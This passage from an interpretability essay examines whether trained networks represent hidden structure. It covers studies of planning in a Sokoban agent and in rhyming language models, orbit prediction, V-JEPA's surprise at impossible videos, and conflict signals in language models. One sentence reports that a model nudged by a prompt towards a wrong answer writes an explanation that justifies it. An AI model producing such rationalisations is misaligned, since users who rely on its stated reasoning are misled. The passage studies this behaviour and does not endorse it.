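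A separate experiment used a network trained to predict video of a car in a valley. Moving the network's activations in a straight line between two positions made the car blurred or its location ambiguous, while moving them along the fitted curve made the car travel smoothly uphill.

These results are consistent with the formula for activations as sums, since a flat circle needs two directions and every point on it is a weighted sum of them. But neither direction means anything by itself, so the idea of one direction per feature fails. The vehicle is better described as a position on the curve. The same is true of the paths that Sarfati and colleagues found in Llama for the mean of a list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder might still assign a latent to each day, and all seven labels could be correct, but together they would leave out the order of the days, such as Tuesday coming between Monday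 and Wednesday.

So far, the method requires researchers to already know how a concept's values are ordered. It works on tasks where the model's answer is the concept itself, but Wurgaft and colleagues say nobody has yet tested it on more abstract cases such as flattery or refusal.

### Wrong about a cow, or about two things?

Suppose a network trained to remove noise from photographs has a direction for horses. When the network receives a noisy picture of a cow at night, the direction becomes active and the network draws a horse. The direction may mean "horse" every time it is active, and the network may sometimes be wrong. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Wentworth points out that someone who lists the inputs that activate this direction will find horses and some dark cows, and may conclude that it is polysemantic.

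Under superposition, the network might instead have a separate direction for dark cows that overlaps with the one for horses. A dark cow would then slightly raise the reading for horses, even though the network had not misclassified the cow as a horse and the horse direction still represented only horses.

The list of activating inputs could be the same in all three cases, so the evidence has to come from what the network does with the activity and how the activity changes with better information:

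| Test | It means "horse" but is sometimes wrong | It means "horse" and also "cow at night" | Another direction overlaps with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what the network draws for a dark cow | A horse | A cow | A cow |
| Turn the direction down for dark cows | The drawing looks more like a cow | The drawing gets worse | Little changes |
| Show a dark scene in which the cow's horns are plainly visible | The activity falls | The activity stays high | The reading stays slightly raised |

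Turning the direction down is a version of the correction that Harding proposed for BERT. The scene with horns helps distinguish an error from a second meaning, because only an error should disappear when the network gets better evidence. None of the tests would be conclusive alone. For example, the network might draw a horse for some other reason, or it might be unable to recognise horns.

Before running such tests, researchers should check their labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but was also active on many that a standard dataset listed as grammatical. Most of the examples they show of these supposedly grammatical sentences were in fact ungrammatical. They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and the majority judgment differed from the dataset's label 25% of the time. In an earlier check,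 native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels, so the language models probably made some mistakes. Still, much of the latent's apparent misfiring was due to wrong labels in the dataset.

The cow is also an easy case because the clean original photograph shows what the network should have drawn. A language model has no such original. If a character in a story mistakes a cow for a horse, "horse" may be the right word to predict, and activity in the horse direction would then help the model predict it.

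### What a label leaves out

Suppose an autoencoder has two latents labelled "salt". One is active on the word "salt" and makes "pepper" more likely. The other is active whenever a story implies that there is salt in a jar, even if the word never appears. It makes the model predict a salty taste if someone tries the contents and thirst if someone eats too much, and it switches off if the contents turn out to be sweet. Both might get the same label because the passages that activate them most strongly all contain the word "salt". On Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya's account, only the second latent is a plausible candidate for representing salt, because of when it activates and how it affects the model's predictions, which the label doesn't describe.

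Smith reaches a similar conclusion from Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. In small language models, Smith found latents that seemed to mark whether a noun was singular or plural when the model processed certain clauses. For many of these latents, the passages that produced the strongest activation suggested something narrower, so a label based on those passages would have missed their role in the clauses. Similarly, a reader can't tell from the label "Arabic" whether a latent responds only to the alphabet or also to the grammar.

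An adequate description of a latent structure would need to include the indirect evidence that activates the direction, the predictions the direction supports and under what conditions, and the observations that turn it off. Steering can reveal some of these predictions. *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* observes that many researchers already use "feature" for a property whose representation they can manipulate to change a model's behaviour sensibly. But a single sensible change, such as more talk of salt, would not distinguish the two latents.

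Klindt and colleagues' theory has a similar gap, although it treats features as latent variables from the start. It describes how a network turns each input into a vector, and under its assumptions the vector's component along some direction will vary with the presence of salt. It doesn't cover what happens when a second observation contradicts the first.

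## Planning and the detection of unexpected events in trained networks

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya trace both planning and the detection of unexpected events to decoupling, the ability of a state to stand for something that isn't currently causing it. Planning depends on decoupling because a plan concerns events that haven't happened yet. Detecting unexpected events also depends on it, because an expectation can fail only if it goes beyond the evidence behind it. For example, someone who takes the white grains in a jar for salt can plan a soup around them before tasting anything, and will notice the mistake if the soup turns out sweet.

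In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called some tasks "representation-hungry". These tasks involve absent, nonexistent or merely possible things, or depend on a property with no simple physical sign, such as an object's value. A sunflower can turn towards the light that falls on it, but someone planning a walk around a lake they can't see seems to need an internal stand-in for the lake. Success at such a task is a reason to look for a representation, but it doesn't prove there is one, because a network might succeed with a large collection of learned reactions, none of which stands for anything absent.

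On the latent-structure account, a state should be decoupled and support predictions about properties the network hasn't observed, and the network should revise the state when those predictions fail. Researchers have mostly tested these three conditions separately, in networks that play games, write verse, predict orbits and process videos.

### Plans in a Sokoban-playing network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error. The network has no built-in model of how boxes move and no built-in procedure for searching ahead. It is recurrent. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the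 8 × 8 board, and the network updates these numbers three times before each move.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". For pushes, probes given a square's 32 numbers in the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 out of 1 for the four directions. Probes given only the contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. When both kinds of probe were also given the eight neighbouring squares, their scores rose to about 0.94 and 0.41 respectively.

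Since decoding alone doesn't establish planning, Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the stored numbers for squares on the short route. They also added the direction for the first step or push along the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route.

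| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the player the long way, using the probes' directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, using random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Send a box the long way, using the probes' directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, using random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random directions sometimes worked, though their success varied widely between sets, so merely disturbing the short route can be enough. The probes' directions worked much more often. The researchers marked only the start of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan the probes decoded afterwards followed the new route.

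A future push can't cause a present state, so these states are decoupled from the pushes they concern. The network formed plans even in levels with no player, where probes decoded routes from boxes to targets although no box could ever move. In these levels, the states are false if they predict pushes, and no player can carry them out if they are instructions. The experiments don't distinguish these readings, and a plan may be both a prediction and an instruction. In some of these levels the plan vanished after many steps, which Bush and colleagues couldn't explain. Perhaps the network registered that nothing was moving, but a network this far from its training conditions could lose a state for many reasons.

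Some evidence also suggests that the network revises its plans. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box. Within a few updates, the decoded plan switched to a longer route, although nothing on the board had changed. In other levels, the researchers added a wall across an obvious route partway through, and the network planned a way around it. Unlike the salt circuit, in which a missing goal would tend to switch off the state that stands for it, this network can keep a plan active while the boxes are still in the wrong places.

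These revisions are individual examples from levels the researchers designed by hand, so it is unclear how often the network corrects a bad plan. When they made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates, the decoded plans gradually became better predictions of what the network later did. But the researchers didn't identify a state that signals that a plan has failed, so the network may keep improving its routes without detecting that the old one was wrong.

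The study is a weak test of the condition about hidden properties, because everything on a Sokoban board is visible. The network has to predict the result of a push, such as a blocked corridor. This is different from inferring what something is from a few of its effects, as people do with salt.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that writes one token at a time, represents possible rhymes before it reaches the end of a line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers split its activations into a sparse set of directions and found that directions for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

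Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a line ending in "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, the researchers added the direction for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. In one example, a line about a peaceful night became one about the path of a lone white rabbit.

The "rabbit" direction was active before the word appeared, so it was decoupled from the word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note that such directions seem to represent the word in general, not just in planning. This strengthens the case for decoupling, because the same direction can then represent the word whether it is present or absent.

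Hanna and Ameisen argue that decoding a future word isn't enough to show planning. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict its later tokens, but the model needs no plan. They require a state to cause the model both to produce the planned word later (forward planning) and to write a context in which the word fits (backward planning). A model that has just read "The capital of Texas" may already have a state for "Austin", but it would write "is" next with or without that state, so there would be no backward planning.

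Researchers tested five versions of the language model Qwen-3, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to choose between "a" and "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice depends on the word that follows, "accountant". Only the largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the directions for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely. Amplifying them where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. The larger models therefore seem to plan one word ahead.

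The models planned less well in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the directions for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line with those for another sound. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for its ordinary rhymes. But it didn't adapt the rest of the line to the new rhyme. When they removed the last word and had the model complete the line while still steering it towards the new sound, it produced the new rhyme about as often with the original line as with the altered one.

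One possible reason is that pre-training puts little pressure on a model to plan. Even if the model would have written "a", the training text supplies "an", and the model makes its next prediction from the correct text. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning may be more useful to models trained on their own output, because they have to continue from their own mistakes.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the search for a plan at the line break in smaller open models. Across 8,640 lines, none of the directions added at the line break changed the rhyme, but the same directions did change it when added just before the rhyming word. This kind of planning may begin somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper also allows that small models might plan in a form its methods couldn't detect. Even in Haiku, the Anthropic researchers found directions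 for the planned word in only about half of the poems.

*What's the plan?* (2026) points to another possible sign of planning. When a prompt biases a model towards a wrong answer, the model often writes an explanation that leads to that answer, so it must represent the answer before it starts to explain. This is weaker evidence of decoupling than the rhyme, because the answer is already in the prompt.

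None of these experiments shows that the models represent a latent structure. The planned rhyme concerns the model's own next words, and suppressing a plan doesn't show how the model responds when a plan fails. A better test of revision would force the second line to begin with words that make "rabbit" impossible, and check whether the model settles on another rhyme before the end of the line.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

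Inferring a latent structure should help a system with tasks it has never practised. Someone who learns that salt melts ice can apply this to any jar they believe contains salt, whether they identified the salt by its taste or by the label. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea to test whether a network that predicts the positions of planets has learned the mechanics behind their orbits.

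Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, given as lists of coordinates. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, and it could generate long orbits accurately. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. The training data gave only positions at regular intervals, so to use Newtonian mechanics the network would have had to infer the masses and relative velocities.

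Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the force on a planet. According to Newton's law of gravitation, the size of the force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network that already tracked these quantities should have needed few examples. When the researchers gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for formulas that matched its predictions. In five samples of solar systems they found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

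F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly led to the correct law every time.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, for the same reason that heavy and light balls fall at the same rate. The orbits therefore contained little evidence about the planet's mass, which affects the force, whereas the comparison model received the mass as an input. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the network could have calculated from the coordinates.

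Vafa and colleagues also ran a broader test, which they call an inductive bias probe, that doesn't depend on any one law. They made 100 small datasets whose correct outputs were simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities, and trained the network further on each. When the network extrapolated to other orbits, it often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in similar states.

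They found something similar in networks trained on the moves of the board game Othello. The networks' top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time. The researchers then assigned each board a random label and trained the networks on a few examples. One score measured whether a network gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. The pre-trained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one 0.71. The other score measured whether a network gave different labels to different boards. The pre-trained transformer did worse on this, scoring 0.62 against the untrained one's 0.84. It tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves.

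The activations may still have contained other information. In Shai and colleagues' experiments on belief states, transformers distinguished histories that had the same next-token prediction. A network may contain information about the whole board and still learn a new task more easily from the legal moves. But that would be a serious limitation for the latent-structure account, because the reason for inferring salt is to make its other properties available when they matter.

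The orbit network can predict a planet's positions beyond those in its input, so its states are partly decoupled from that input. But Vafa and colleagues found little sign that it used hidden properties to make these predictions, and they didn't test whether it revises them when a planet leaves its path.

### Surprise at impossible videos

Infants tend to look longer at impossible events, such as a ball disappearing after it rolls behind a screen, than at similar possible ones. Psychologists take this as a sign that the infants expected the ball to still be there. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to V-JEPA, a video network developed at Meta.

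V-JEPA has an encoder, which turns video into vectors, and a predictor. During training, it receives videos with parts masked out and learns to predict the encoder's vectors for the missing parts. It doesn't have to predict every pixel. To test it, Garrido and colleagues gave it the first frames of a video and calculated

surprise = distance between the predicted and actual vectors for the next frames

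They repeated this throughout each video. The videos came in pairs that differed in a single event, which was possible in one and impossible in the other. The network counted as correct if its surprise was higher for the impossible video, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

On three sets of videos, V-JEPA scored 98%, 66% and 62%. Networks with random weights stayed near chance, though some did slightly better because of superficial differences between the videos. A network that predicts pixels did only marginally better than the random ones, as did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024 that can describe videos in words. The comparison with these two models is less direct, because the researchers had to ask them which video was impossible, and it isn't evidence about current models.

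The average scores combine very different results for different kinds of event. In tests of whether objects continue to exist when out of sight, a smaller V-JEPA scored 86% on the first set of videos, while random networks scored 51%. The smaller V-JEPA did not do significantly better than random networks on collisions or on solid objects passing through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that the network may need to interact with objects to learn about them. They also chose the number of past frames that gave the best result for each network and each kind of event, so the scores show each network's best performance rather than its performance with one fixed setting.

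The hidden ball is closer to a latent structure than a Sokoban plan or a rhyme is. No frame shows the ball while it is behind the screen, but V-JEPA's predictions depend on its still being there. V-JEPA therefore meets the condition about hidden properties for some properties of objects. Its prediction about the ball is also decoupled from the ball's current appearance, although the network can use earlier frames that showed the ball.

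Garrido and colleagues calculate the surprise themselves, and V-JEPA does not use it to revise its predictions. During training, an algorithm uses a similar prediction error to adjust the weights. After training, no part of the network receives the error, so even a large one does not affect what the network does next. The experimenters use the surprise to find out what the network predicted, much as a biologist can tell that a frog has swallowed a pebble even if the frog never detects the mistake. The infants' surprise, by contrast, affects where they look.

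V-JEPA might still update its predictions as new frames arrive. Researchers could test this by lowering the screen again after showing that the ball is gone, then raising it to reveal the ball. The network's prediction error should rise when the ball reappears if it had stopped predicting the ball. If it only compared each new frame with a general prediction that balls persist, it might predict the ball's return.

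### Surprise and conflict inside language models

A language model's prediction error on a token is easy to calculate as the token's surprise, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave the token. The penalty for a probe uses the same formula. Surprise alone doesn't mean that the model was wrong. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely to come next, and the model gives them equal probabilities, whichever one appears will have a surprise of about 10 bits. The entropy of the model's prediction is the average surprise to expect if the prediction is right, and it can be calculated before the next token appears. In this example it is also about 10 bits. A token is better evidence of a mistake when its surprise is far above the entropy.

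Researchers have looked for signs that models themselves detect such mismatches. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), the researchers wrote texts in two versions, one consistent and one containing a contradiction. They could tell the versions apart from the models' activations, at a layer that depended on how complex the meaning was. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) trained a probe to detect conflicts token by token while a model reasons. Both studies show that the models contain information about conflicts. But the researchers chose the labels and trained the detectors, so the results don't show what Baker and colleagues describe as a system actually using its representations.

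Single neurons can also follow a kind of prediction error. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "dopamine neurons", named after brain cells whose activity rises when a reward is better than expected and falls when it is worse. In one maths problem, the model started with high confidence but made a mistake between the 300th and 400th tokens, and the activation of one such neuron dipped at the mistaken step. In another, the model unexpectedly solved the problem, and activation was higher. The comparison with dopamine is suggestive, but the researchers had selected 50 neurons per layer for this role, and these examples show only a correlation, not that the dip helps the model notice its mistake.

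Steering can test whether a model uses such a signal. In one experiment in *Slot Machines* (2026), a study of how language models keep track of several people or things, a model had to answer "yes" if it detected a conflict. Strengthening the model's representation of the entity mentioned before the current one in the MLPs made "yes" more likely, and weakening it made "yes" less likely. Steering the representation of the current entity made "yes" more likely in both directions, which suggests that this steering just damaged the model's processing. The first result is therefore better evidence that the model uses the earlier entity to detect conflicts. However, the model was asked about conflicts, so the experiment doesn't show that it looks for them unprompted.

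*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of a surprise signal that affects behaviour. It identifies directions in a language model's activations that track how surprising the latest token was. Replacing a token with a less expected one tended to raise the entropy of the model's next prediction, meaning that the model became less certain about what would follow. With the text unchanged, moving the activations along these directions towards high surprise also raised the entropy, and moving them towards low surprise lowered it. Damage to the model could explain the rise, but probably not the fall.

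The experiment used ten texts at each of several starting levels of entropy. Testing several levels matters because surprising tokens are common in texts that are hard to predict. A direction could therefore represent the unpredictability of the text instead of the unexpectedness of a particular token, and either would justify less confident predictions. Comparing texts with similar starting entropy reduces this problem but may not remove it.

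Even if the directions encode surprise, they seem to act more like the total error in the salt circuit than its separate error units. Higher entropy means the model is less certain in general, but it doesn't show which expectation failed or whether the model has replaced the inference behind it. Llama also became less certain when the numbers in its prompt changed, and surprising verbs affected later predictions in Ding's experiments, but neither result identified a signal that caused the effect.

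The proposed experiment with two invented powders could test whether surprise helps the network revise a particular inference. After "grey, taste, sweet", the network should stop predicting that the powder will melt ice. Researchers could hold the surprise directions at their usual level when "sweet" appears, while checking that the network still encodes the taste. If the network still changes its prediction about the ice, the revision doesn't depend on the surprise signal. If it continues to predict melting, the signal is part of how the network corrects a false inference.
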